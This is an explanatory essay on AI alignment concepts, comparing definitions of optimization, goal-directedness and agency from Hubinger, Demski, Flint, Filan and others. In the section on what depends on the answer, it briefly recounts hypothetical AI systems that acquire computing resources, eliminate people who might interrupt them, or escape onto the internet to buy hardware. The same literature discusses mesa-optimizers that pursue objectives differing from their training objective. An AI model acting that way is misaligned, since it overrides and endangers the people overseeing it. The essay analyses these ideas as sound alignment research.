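# Optimization, goal-directedness and agency: why no accepted hierarchy relates them

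## Three concepts and what a hierarchy between them would require

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use the concepts of optimization, goal-directedness and agency to describe systems whose behaviour tends towards particular outcomes. In everyday speech, to optimize something is to make it as good as possible by some measure, as a courier does by shortening a delivery route. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly. An optimization problem consists of a set of allowed candidates and an objective function that scores each of them, and solving it means finding a candidate with the best score. Goal-directedness is the property of aiming at a goal. The wiki entry *Goal-Directedness* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate takes place, describes a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. An agent, in the plain sense that *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery*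 (2025) takes from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, is an entity able to act, and agency is the exercise of that ability.

Optimization, goal-directedness and agency occur together so often in human life that an order among them seems natural. Someone who plans a journey acts, has a destination and compares routes to it, and so counts as an agent, a goal-directed system and an optimizer at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nearly equates agency with goal-directedness, defining agency as observable goal-directed behaviour in which a system steers outcomes towards targets despite obstacles. Alex Flint places goal-directed agents inside a wider class of "optimizing systems", physical systems that move towards a small set of target states from many starting points. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency that draws on biology, goal-directedness is the tendency of an autonomous organization,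 such as an organism, to maintain or recover the conditions that keep it viable. Agency in the strong sense also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with the world in light of what has not yet happened. Agency cannot be both the same as goal-directedness and narrower than it, so either these works mean different things by the words or one of them is wrong.

### The question in the 2021 review

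In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness, mostly in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) but also in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. They asked, among other things, whether researchers needed the concept at all, since it might be optimization or agency under another name. They hoped to find that concepts were the same or that one simply included another, but they found the literature "far from settled" on any such hierarchy.

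Shimi, Campolo and Collman gathered what other writers had assumed about goal-directed systems, rather than starting from their own definition, and turned the recurring assumptions into five tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes them. The possible goals must form a restricted set. Describing the system by its goal must help to explain and predict what it does. The system must adapt when its surroundings change, and it must take long-term consequences into account. The more goal-directed a system is, the more efficiently it should reach its goal. Shimi, Campolo and Collman then compared goal-directedness with two meanings of optimization and with several accounts of agency. Some writers built search into goal-directedness, while others ascribed goals to devices that search for nothing, so they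 concluded that neither concept can be said to include the other without rejecting half of the literature. They also found a significant but imperfect overlap between goal-directedness and agency.

Because a method of this kind records how people use the terms, it can show that existing definitions disagree, but not that a better definition would also fail to produce a tidy order. One reader made the related complaint that he would rather look for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense, and count it against those arguments if none existed. Shimi replied that proving no such definition exists looked extremely hard, and that formalizing what people already mean would at least give researchers something to test the arguments with.

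### What an inclusion claim commits one to

An inclusion claim has the form "everything that falls under one concept also falls under another". For example, "agents are optimizers" means that every system that is an agent is also an optimizer. A single agent that is not an optimizer refutes this claim, but it could still be true that every optimizer is an agent. Two concepts are equal if each includes the other, so a counterexample in either direction refutes an equality. A full hierarchy would be a chain of inclusions, for example that every agent is goal-directed and every goal-directed system is an optimizer. This chain implies that every agent is an optimizer, so an agent that does not optimize would show that at least one of the inclusions is false, but not which one.

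*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of the word and gives an example of each without the other. An optimizer can be a program that solves a computational optimization problem, or a system that reliably pushes its environment in some direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best values for variables under linear constraints, fits only the first meaning. If someone connected its output to the controls of a simulated world, there would be no reason to expect that output to push the world in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error and keeps its estimates in a table, comes to steer its environment systematically, but according to Skalse it runs no optimization algorithm internally. This second example is less secure, because the agent compares options by score when it picks the highest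 entry in a row of the table, and a generous definition of search would include that.

One commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that every program runs on a physical machine, which is part of the world, so a solver that drives its own memory towards a solution is already optimizing its environment. Skalse replied by comparing two computers, one that solves linear programs very fast and one that solves them while also trying to stop people from switching it off. The fast one might be the better solver, so power does not explain the difference between them. The commenter is right only if "environment" includes the machine's own memory, but then knowing that a machine optimizes its environment does not let us conclude anything about what it does to the people around it.

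"Optimizer" has at least two senses, so "agents are optimizers" can express several claims, one for each pair of definitions. "Agent" adds more, because it has no single accepted definition either. Wooldridge and Jennings said as much in 1995, in a passage that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds the same lack of consensus in the early literature, citing Weiss's 1999 account that the only general agreement was that autonomy is central. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, does not choose among the candidate definitions. Biologists have a similar difficulty with goals. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which they attribute goals, including the mid-twentieth-century debate over apparent purpose in the living world and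 the debate over whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. Even with only two definitions for each of the three concepts, six ordered pairs of concepts and four combinations of definitions per pair give 24 separate inclusion claims.

A definition can also settle a claim in advance. Another commenter on Skalse's post reserves "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions, which makes every agent an optimizer in the problem-solving sense by definition. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely call the learner with the table an agent, but under this definition it isn't one if Skalse is right about how it works internally.

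### What depends on the answer

Arguments about AI risk sometimes establish that a system has one of these properties, then draw a conclusion that depends on its having another. Skalse takes an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which considers software intended as a mere tool that searches for solutions to problems set by a user. Bostrom argues that if the software's search methods are sophisticated enough, it may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. This moves from a premise about a strong search process to a conclusion about a system that acts on the world, and Skalse knows of no good argument for that step.

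His commenters proposed some mechanisms. An optimizer might search for the program that will produce an answer soonest, and select one that gets onto the internet and buys extra hardware. Training might also turn a network that only solves problems early on into one that later steers its surroundings. Both are possible, but they are predictions about particular designs and training procedures, and neither follows from the meaning of "optimizer".

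Other arguments openly assume the property as a premise. The simple model in *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* assumes that transformative AI will be agentic and that such agentic systems will seek power. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats an agent's efforts to become more intelligent as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour rather than its defining mark, but still as crucial to the broad argument for AI risk. Someone who has shown only that a system optimizes, in some sense, must also show that systems that optimize in that sense are agentic before the first argument applies, or goal-directed before the second does. *Dreams of AI alignment*, a sceptical essay, finds it weird that people profess to worry about "goal-directed optimizers" while admitting that they are not sure what these are.

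### Behavioural and structural definitions

A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does or would do. A structural definition requires particular parts or processes inside the system, such as a search or a stored goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines "optimizer" structurally, so whether a system is one depends on the algorithm it physically runs, not on its inputs and outputs. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, leads to behavioural definitions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds the same split in attempts to detect goals in AI systems and argues that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively.

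Two technical terms recur in both sorts of definition. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) represents an agent as a policy π that takes the history h_t up to time t and a goal ψ, and returns an action a_t. The policy specifies the system's behaviour but not the internal process that produces it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, higher for the more preferred, and is one way to write down a goal. Behaviour alone does little to determine a system's utility function. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick fits the function that gives 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. If "optimizer" meant "system that fits some utility function", everything would be an optimizer, and "agents are optimizers" would be true but uninformative.

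Systems that behave the same way can work very differently inside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares two maze-solvers, one with a good set of heuristics and one that runs a depth-first search, following each path until it reaches a dead end and then backing up to the last junction. Shimi objected that the two would behave alike only in the mazes used to train and test them. He is probably right about heuristics, but replacing them with stored routes meets the objection. If the search is run once on each maze in a finite set and the routes are saved, a program can look up the same answer the search would give for every maze in the set, without doing any searching of its own.

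A behavioural definition has to treat these two programs alike, while a structural definition that requires search includes only the program that searches. If a behavioural concept covers that program, it must also cover the lookup program, so it cannot be a subset of the structural concept. The structural concept could still be a subset of the behavioural one. Refuting that requires a system that searches but whose behaviour shows no sign of it, such as Skalse's solver with its output connected to controls it was never meant for.

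One can fairly object that nobody could build a lookup table for a world as varied as the real one. This objection replaces the strict inclusion with a conditional claim that, within realistic limits, anything that behaves as if it had a goal also contains a goal and a process that pursues it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers conjectures of this kind and suggests restricting them to sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently diverse environments. A table of maze routes is not a counterexample to a claim restricted in this way. Only evidence about the systems that people can build, or that training produces, would show whether the claim is true.

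### Concepts that come in degrees

The discussion so far has treated each concept as all or nothing, but few writers do. *The AI Agent Index* calls a system agentic if it shows a combination of properties, including goal-directedness, "to some significant degree". The 2021 review assumed only that goal-directedness has levels, some of which may not be comparable with others.

If agency and optimization come in degrees, the claim that agents are optimizers needs thresholds. Let a(x) and o(x) be the degrees, from 0 to 1, to which a system x is an agent and an optimizer. The claim then becomes "if a(x) is at least s, then o(x) is at least t". As t rises from near 0 to near 1, the claim goes from having almost no content to being refuted by almost any agent. Some definitions already include thresholds. *General agents contain world models* defines a bounded agent by a maximum goal depth n and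 a failure rate δ, which limits how far the agent's chance of achieving goals up to that depth may fall below an optimal agent's.

The alternative is to drop the thresholds and claim that more of one property brings more of the other, so that o(x) exceeds o(y) whenever a(x) exceeds a(y). Refuting this claim requires two comparable systems. Neither version implies the other. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for agency and 0.6 for optimization, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. With both thresholds at 0.5, both systems are agents and optimizers, so the inclusion holds for this pair, but the system with more agency optimizes less. If the scores are instead 0.8 and 0.4 for one system and 0.6 and 0.3 for the other, optimization rises with agency, but the inclusion fails because both systems are agents and neither is an optimizer.

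### Six test systems

Inclusion claims are easiest to check on cases so simple that nobody disputes what happens in them. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a set of notes on a personal wiki, lists more than a dozen questions that might distinguish the terms, such as whether the system searches through a list of potential answers, whether it has an explicit model of the world, and how well it keeps working when the environment changes. The notes also include possible test cases, including a thermostat, a plant and a chess program. The six systems below differ on most of these points.

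- A ball in a valley. Released anywhere on the slopes, it rolls down, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom.
- A thermostat. It compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- A growing tree. It grows from a seed towards its full size, and it sprouts again after someone cuts off a branch.
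- A program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. The function f(x) = (x² − 2)² reaches its minimum of zero at √2, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts from a guess, subtracts a small multiple of the slope and repeats until the slope is almost zero. From a guess of 1, where the slope is −4, a multiple of 0.001 gives 1.004 as the next estimate.
- A novice chess player. This is a person who knows the rules, plays to win and loses nearly every game against experienced opponents.
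- A trained policy that no longer learns. A training process has adjusted the weights of a neural network until its actions earned a high reward, and engineers have then frozen the weights. From that point on, as Hubinger and colleagues note, the actions no longer depend on the training objective. Whether the frozen weights carry out a search is a further question, which the description leaves open.

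## Optimization as a search inside the system

A structural definition of optimization has to state which internal process counts. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called this approach "very mechanistic" and said that optimization in general is notoriously difficult to define. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of one of its core problems, reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted, although people tend to feel that they can recognize one.

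### The parts of the definition

The search space is a set S of candidates, which may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. The objective is a function f that scores each candidate. Selection uses the scores to prefer some candidates to others, so that the system ends up with an x in S for which f(x) is high. In a route planner, the candidates are routes, the score is the travel time (lower is better), and the program returns the fastest route it has found. A program that compares only twenty routes out of a million and keeps the best of them is still an optimizer, though a poor one, because the definition does not require it to find the fastest route there is.

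Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them with respect to an objective. Planning algorithms also count because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not count because the designer did the search, looking through possible tools for one that would do the job. Similarly, training an image classifier involves a search for weights that give few errors, but the finished network generally does not search.

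The word "internally" therefore separates a system that optimizes from a system that something else has optimized. In machine learning, one network can be both. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and if the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective may then differ from the one used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness but produced human brains that search for ways to achieve other things, as when people decide not to have children.

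"Explicitly represented" is harder to apply. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who otherwise finds the definition promising, asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The difficulty arises even for the program that computes √2. Its code needs only the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and may never contain the function it minimizes, (x² − 2)². It would be pedantic to exclude the program for that, since anyone can recover the function from the slope, up to a constant. But if a recoverable objective is enough, the definition should limit how much work the recovery may take, and it doesn't.

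What counts as "search" is also unclear. A program can minimize (x − 3)² by differentiating it and solving 2(x − 3) = 0, which gives x = 3. It solves an optimization problem without comparing candidates. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They say it is hard to tell whether a given neural network is an optimizer, both because of this and because people can understand little of what happens inside one.

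### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues' definition leaves out many systems that people call optimizers. Partly in response to it, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of processes. He started from a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. By this measure, a process optimizes more strongly when it hits a smaller target within a space of possibilities. A process that reliably reaches one particular outcome out of 1,024 equally likely ones has in effect halved the space ten times, or performed ten bits of optimization. Demski argued that "space of possibilities" means something different for a search algorithm than for a missile.

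His example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It repeatedly constructs a candidate and receives a score for it, finding better candidates over many rounds before it outputs one. It can try any element of the space, the quality of a candidate does not depend on what it tried earlier, and bad candidates waste only computing time. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to adjust its course. The missile flies only one path, so it cannot try another for comparison, and each turn changes which turns remain possible. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with a hypothetical device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back. Someone who used this device to locate the missile's target would be selecting, because they could visit a wrong place and return.

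In simulated annealing, the candidates and the objective are given, so an observer can compare the final output with a randomly chosen candidate. To make a similar comparison for a missile, the observer has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided flight would have looked like. The observer may also have to infer the objective, since a controller need not contain one.

Many systems both search and control. Demski classes a chess program as a controller, because every move it plays in the real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Powerful controllers often search internally, usually using a model of their surroundings. Such a controller can find the best plan according to its model and still fail in the world because the model is wrong.

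Demski did not manage to draw a sharp line between selection and control. He considered defining selection as a process in which only the final result matters, and control as one in which every outcome along the way matters. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it seems to him clearly a selection process even though organisms live and die throughout it. He also raised the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. That would be less of a problem for a structural definition than it looks, because a chess program generates moves and scores them whichever analysis one finds useful.

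Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it performs selection. Demski thought this choice "isn't obviously right". Excluding bottle caps makes sense if the worry is about systems that pursue the wrong objective, but the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments. He thought systems start to look like agents at some point before they contain a search.

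### Amortized optimization

A system can also give the answers a search would give because a search took place earlier. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, considers families of problems of the form "find the y that minimizes f(y; x)", where the context x varies between problems. Instead of solving each problem separately, one can train a model to map x directly to a good y. The optimization is called amortized because the heavy computation of training is spread over all the later problems, which the model answers with little computation. In one of Amos's examples, the trained model takes 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that take about 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality.

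The program for √2 minimizes (y² − x)² for x = 2. To amortize the whole family of square-root problems, one could solve the problem for x = 1 and x = 4, where the answers are 1 and 2, and fit the line y = (x + 2)/3 through those points. For x = 2, the line gives 1.33 with one addition and one division, while the true root is about 1.41. Amos calls such a model fully amortized because, once trained, it never accesses the objective f. A semi-amortized model does access f, typically by iterating. For example, it might start from 1.33 and improve it with a few steps of gradient descent, which is a form of search.

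In reinforcement learning, the context is the situation a system faces and the answer is an action, so a learned policy is often an amortized optimizer. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, contrasts such policies with "direct" optimizers, which compute a response to each new situation on the spot, for example by building a tree of possible moves. He thinks people do both. They respond mostly from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when a task is new and important to them.

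Chess is the clearest example of how far amortization can go. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained neural networks on these 15 billion estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people online, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain this, because virtually every new game reaches positions that never occurred in training.

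Ruoss and colleagues describe the play as free of explicit search, meaning that nothing outside the network looks ahead through sequences of moves. Whether it is free of search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense is less clear. The network takes a position and one move, and returns an estimate. A short loop around it runs through all the legal moves and plays the one with the highest estimate. The loop selects among candidate moves using the estimates as scores, so network and loop together fit a generous reading of the definition, while the network alone need not. A third design in the same work is trained to match Stockfish's choice of move. It outputs a probability for each possible move and plays the most probable one. This design also picks the move with the highest number, but that number measures how likely Stockfish was to choose the move, and only indirectly how good the move is.

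The network also sometimes drifted between different ways of winning without completing any, which a planner would avoid. The training data counted every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so several moves could look equally good in a won position. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the play that earned the rating involved some search.

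Whether training produces a searching system or an amortized one depends on where it pays to do the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend and must prepare a system for N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Building a system that can do x bits of searching when it runs costs f(x) bits. The rest of the budget, P − f(x), goes into tuning the policy and is divided among the N situations, whereas the search can be applied in full to whichever situation arises. Each situation therefore receives

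(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, which is greatest where f′(x) = N, provided that f rises ever more steeply and the budget is large enough. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, for example, the best x is N/2. With two kinds of situation the system should do 1 bit of search, and this raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With ten it should do 5 bits, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. So the more varied the environment, the more there is to gain from search. The model assumes that situations share nothing a policy could exploit, however, and chess positions evidently share a great deal.

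### Why goal-directed systems might be a subset of searching systems

If optimization is internal search, goal-directedness could be search with further conditions attached. Ngo's account of goal-directed agency can be read in this way. He lists six criteria, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained on third-person data might predict physical events very well and contain nothing that stands for itself.
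- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only ways of dividing a question into smaller questions.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes. People depart from this when they keep to a rule whatever follows.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off.
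- Coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best, unlike a person torn between two aims.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, and doesn't just continue the same pattern of behaviour.

The argument for inclusion depends on two criteria, planning and consequentialism. Planning provides a search space of behaviour sequences. Consequentialism provides an objective, the value of the outcomes, and requires the system to select by it. A system that fully meets both criteria therefore searches through plans for one that scores well, and it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition apart from the doubt about explicit representation. The other four criteria only remove systems from the class. Shimi, Campolo and Collman suggested this reading in their 2021 review, with self-awareness as their example of an added condition.

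Requiring planning as well as search makes the class of optimizers strictly smaller, because gradient descent searches but doesn't plan. Ngo criticizes Hubinger and colleagues' definition for not separating "local" optimizers, such as gradient descent, from planners such as humans.

The inclusion is less secure if the criteria are matters of degree. Ngo offers the six criteria as a starting point and does not say how to combine them. Suppose we averaged them and called a system goal-directed if it scored at least 0.7. A system that scored 0.9 on five criteria and zero on planning would average 0.75, so it would count as goal-directed without considering any plans. The inclusion holds only if planning and consequentialism are necessary conditions, each with its own threshold. Treating them this way is natural, since it is hard to see how a system that compares no plans could be highly consequentialist,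 but it goes beyond what Ngo claims.

### Testing the inclusion in both directions

A thermostat is the usual counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system searches. Daniel Dennett is willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. It does not search, because it applies a fixed rule without scoring "heating on" against "heating off". But on Ngo's criteria, a device that considers no plans has no goal. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample only under a behavioural definition of goal-directedness, and a defender of the structural definition can deny that it is goal-directed.

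Denying that Demski's missile has a goal is harder than denying that a thermostat has one. The missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, and it corrects its course when the target turns, so most people would readily say that it is trying to hit the target. Demski supposes, without being sure how real missiles work, that it steers by explicit formulas and never compares alternative courses. If so, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it has a model of the world and represents what it is meant to achieve. Someone who thinks the missile does have a goal therefore has a reason to reject search as a requirement, even if they think thermostats have no goals.

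Conversely, on Ngo's account, two examples show that a system can search without being goal-directed. The program for √2 considers only numbers, none of which is a plan for affecting the world, so it does not seem goal-directed. Rohin Shah's example is an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A. It can search through its actions and choose by that criterion, but few people would call the criterion a goal.

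Hubinger and colleagues use "goal", in quotation marks, more broadly, for whatever a system optimizes for. In this sense the program's goal is to make (x² − 2)² small, and search and the pursuit of a goal coincide by definition. With Ngo's sense of "goal", the systems that pursue goals are a strict subset of those that search. With Hubinger and colleagues' sense, the two sets are close to equal, although both accounts start from the same internal process.

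### What internal structure predicts

Defenders of structural definitions accept odd verdicts about thermostats and missiles because they want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has yet observed, and its internal workings can reveal this when its past behaviour does not. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to navigate mazes, where it is rewarded for reaching a door and every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit everything it has done so far equally well, but they would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the system chooses its path by searching, we can tell which behaviour to expect from the objective used in the search.

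Whether a system searches at all also affects how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Given x = 100, the straight line fitted earlier returns 34, while gradient descent on (y² − 100)², started from 1 with the same small multiple of 0.001, still arrives at 10. Both give reasonable answers for x between 1 and 4, so an observer who saw only those answers could not predict the gap. Millidge expects a similar difference in larger systems. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortized one depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes and should stay closer to what it did before. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) reports a milder difference in simulated control tasks. Policies computed in one pass were near the optimum but in some cases missed it, while a method that refined its answer step by step found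 the optimum, even for problems it had not met in training.

A behavioural definition can, however, include what a system would do as well as what it has done. The maze system's behaviour among blue doors would settle the matter without anyone examining its internals. A structural definition has a practical advantage, because nobody can run every test in advance and some tests are dangerous. But people can seldom use that advantage while they cannot read a network's objective from its weights.

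The argument also does not show that goals require search. Someone who knows a thermostat's wiring can predict its behaviour in a new room very well, even though the thermostat does no search. Knowing a system's mechanism helps with prediction whether or not that mechanism is search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for one to expect a coherent objective, but they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

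### Verdicts on the six systems

The table applies Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer and Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness, treating planning and consequentialism as necessary. "Own verdict" means the verdict on the system or its class is stated in the definition's source. "Application" means the verdict follows from the definition but is not stated in the source.

| System | Optimizer by internal search | Goal-directed by Ngo's criteria |
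|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No (application) | No (application) |
| Thermostat | No (application) | No (application) |
| Growing tree | No (own verdict, on plants) | No (application) |
| Program for √2 | Yes (own verdict, on learning algorithms such as gradient descent) | No (application) |
| Novice chess player | Yes (own verdict, on humans) | Yes, to a degree (own verdict, on humans) |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Open (own verdict) | Open (application) |

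The ball resembles the bottle cap, except that the valley may not have been designed, so there may be no search in the ball's history. The tree's history does include a search, or something like one, in the form of evolution. Hubinger and colleagues hold that plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

The novice counts as an optimizer because neither definition requires the search to succeed. A beginner who considers three moves and plays the one that looks best has searched, even if all three lose. But a player who always opens with the same pawn out of habit, because a friend once recommended it, is not searching when making that move.

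Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned algorithm, such as a trained policy, may or may not be an optimizer. They state that a purely tabular model never will be, which rules out a frozen table that lists one action for every situation. A policy whose frozen weights carry out a tree search is an optimizer, even if it had the same training objective as the table and acted the same way in every situation that arose during training.

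## Optimization as robust movement towards a target

Hubinger and colleagues do not count a tree that sprouts again after losing a branch as an optimizer, because it does not search. Yet the tree ends up fully grown from many starting points and after many kinds of damage. Other definitions of optimization are based on where a system ends up and how hard it is to stop it getting there, regardless of its internal workings.

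### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, which Demski took as his starting point, comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires an ordering of the possible outcomes by preference and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is, which for a finite set can be plain counting. If N outcomes are possible and n of them are at least as preferred as the one reached, the process has exerted

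−log₂(n/N)

bits of optimization power. This gives the ten bits of the earlier example for one outcome in 1,024, and about 20 bits for one in a million. Because n includes every outcome that is as good or better, improbable details earn nothing. A shuffled pack of cards comes out in an order that had a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but if nobody prefers one order to another, then n = N and the score is zero.

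An observer who chooses the preference ordering afterwards can give any process a high score. If someone flips a coin 30 times, any particular string of heads and tails had a 1 in 2³⁰ chance, so an observer who supposes that a mind wanted exactly this string credits it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the description of later events by more than the length of the statement. There must also be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, saying so describes its behavior without the added claim that it wants to land heads. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion more than a physical one, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people from the workings of their brains and would not need to treat them as optimizers.

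The measure also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit as a default probability distribution, which describes what one would expect if nobody acted or if they took some default action. Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) gives an example of how much the result depends on this baseline. In it, space probes land on a planet hidden by fog and roll together into clusters because the surface is covered in craters. Someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed would find the clusters very improbable and measure a lot of optimization, while someone with a map of the craters would have predicted them and would measure hardly any.

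### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) gave counterexamples to a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly. One counterexample is a bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues took from this post. Water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill without the cap, so the cap meets these definitions, though it is only a rigid object.

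Filan conceded that this case does not defeat Yudkowsky's version, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any that mentions optimization. He was uneasy about this reply, because a system might optimize badly in ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and it should surely still count as an optimizer.

His second example, his liver, has no such simple description. Without a working liver, Filan would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to imagine anything else his liver could do, given the rest of his body, that would raise the balance. The liver would therefore count as a powerful optimizer of his bank balance, which seems wrong. He concluded that a definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm a system carries out. Ideally, one could then tell whether a program is an optimizer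 by reading its code before running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met this standard.

The comparative definition can also exclude things that do optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a type of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In a simple case of this type, a gardener keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C by hand, while an automatic heater stands by to take over if she stops. The temperature would be the same without her, so the comparative definition implies that she does not optimize it, although she plainly does.

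### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), also defines optimization by behaviour, but he looks at a whole physical system and how it responds to disturbances. An optimizing system has a set of configurations called the basin of attraction and a smaller set called the target configuration set. From any configuration in the basin, the system tends to evolve towards the target set, even when something perturbs it on the way. In dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under fixed rules, the target set is called an attractor.

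Flint imagines an optimizing system made up of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and reasons to follow it. If someone removes a wall, the builders put it back, so the chamber as a whole tends towards containing the house in the blueprint. Colliding billiard balls and an orbiting satellite are not optimizing systems, because they don't return to a target after a disturbance. The balls do come to rest, but moving one in mid-course changes where they all stop. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one.

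Flint's definition has to assume that perturbations stop for long enough for the system to reach its target. Someone who pulls the ball back up the slope every few seconds can keep it from the bottom forever without taking it out of the valley. A reviewer of Flint's essay called the clause about perturbations redundant because a push that leaves the system inside the basin cannot change where it ends up, but this is true of a single push and not of pushes that never stop.

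Flint describes optimizing systems by three further properties, all of which come in degrees.

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can perturb the system, and how strongly, without changing where it tends to go. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to another street, but perhaps not with changes to critical memory in its computer.
- Duality is the extent to which one part does the optimizing and another part undergoes it. A robot that moves a vase is a clear case. A tree has no such division, because its DNA does nothing without the cells, and the cells need the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.
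- Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a new target by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells can send the robot's vase to a different place, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

Flint's comparison of two valleys shows how these properties can vary together. In the first valley, which contains only a ball, a barrier across the slope is enough to keep the ball from reaching the bottom. In the second, a robot whose goal is to get the ball down can lift it over the barrier, which makes the system more robust to obstacles. The system is also fragile in a new way, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot, and a reversed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

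The bottle cap does not meet Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. One could enlarge the basin to include water outside the bottle, but an ordinary cap does nothing to bring that water back. Flint treats these two reasons as the same point. The second is more useful because it does not depend on where one draws the basin.

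Flint's answer on the liver is less direct. A person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, since the person can overcome many obstacles. He argues that we usually can't ask which part of such a system is the optimizer, just as we can't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This avoids Filan's question, but a simpler answer was available. If someone empties Filan's bank account, Filan may work longer hours, while his liver goes on as before. The liver does respond when levels of certain substances in his blood change. A test of robustness can therefore separate what the liver regulates from what merely depends on it.

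### The edges of a basin

Flint's first example of an optimizing system is a computer running the program for √2. Subtracting 0.001 times the slope turns an estimate x into

x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the program continues from the new value, and how well it recovers depends on that value. Most other kinds of code would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

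| Value written over x | Next estimate | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08 | √2 |
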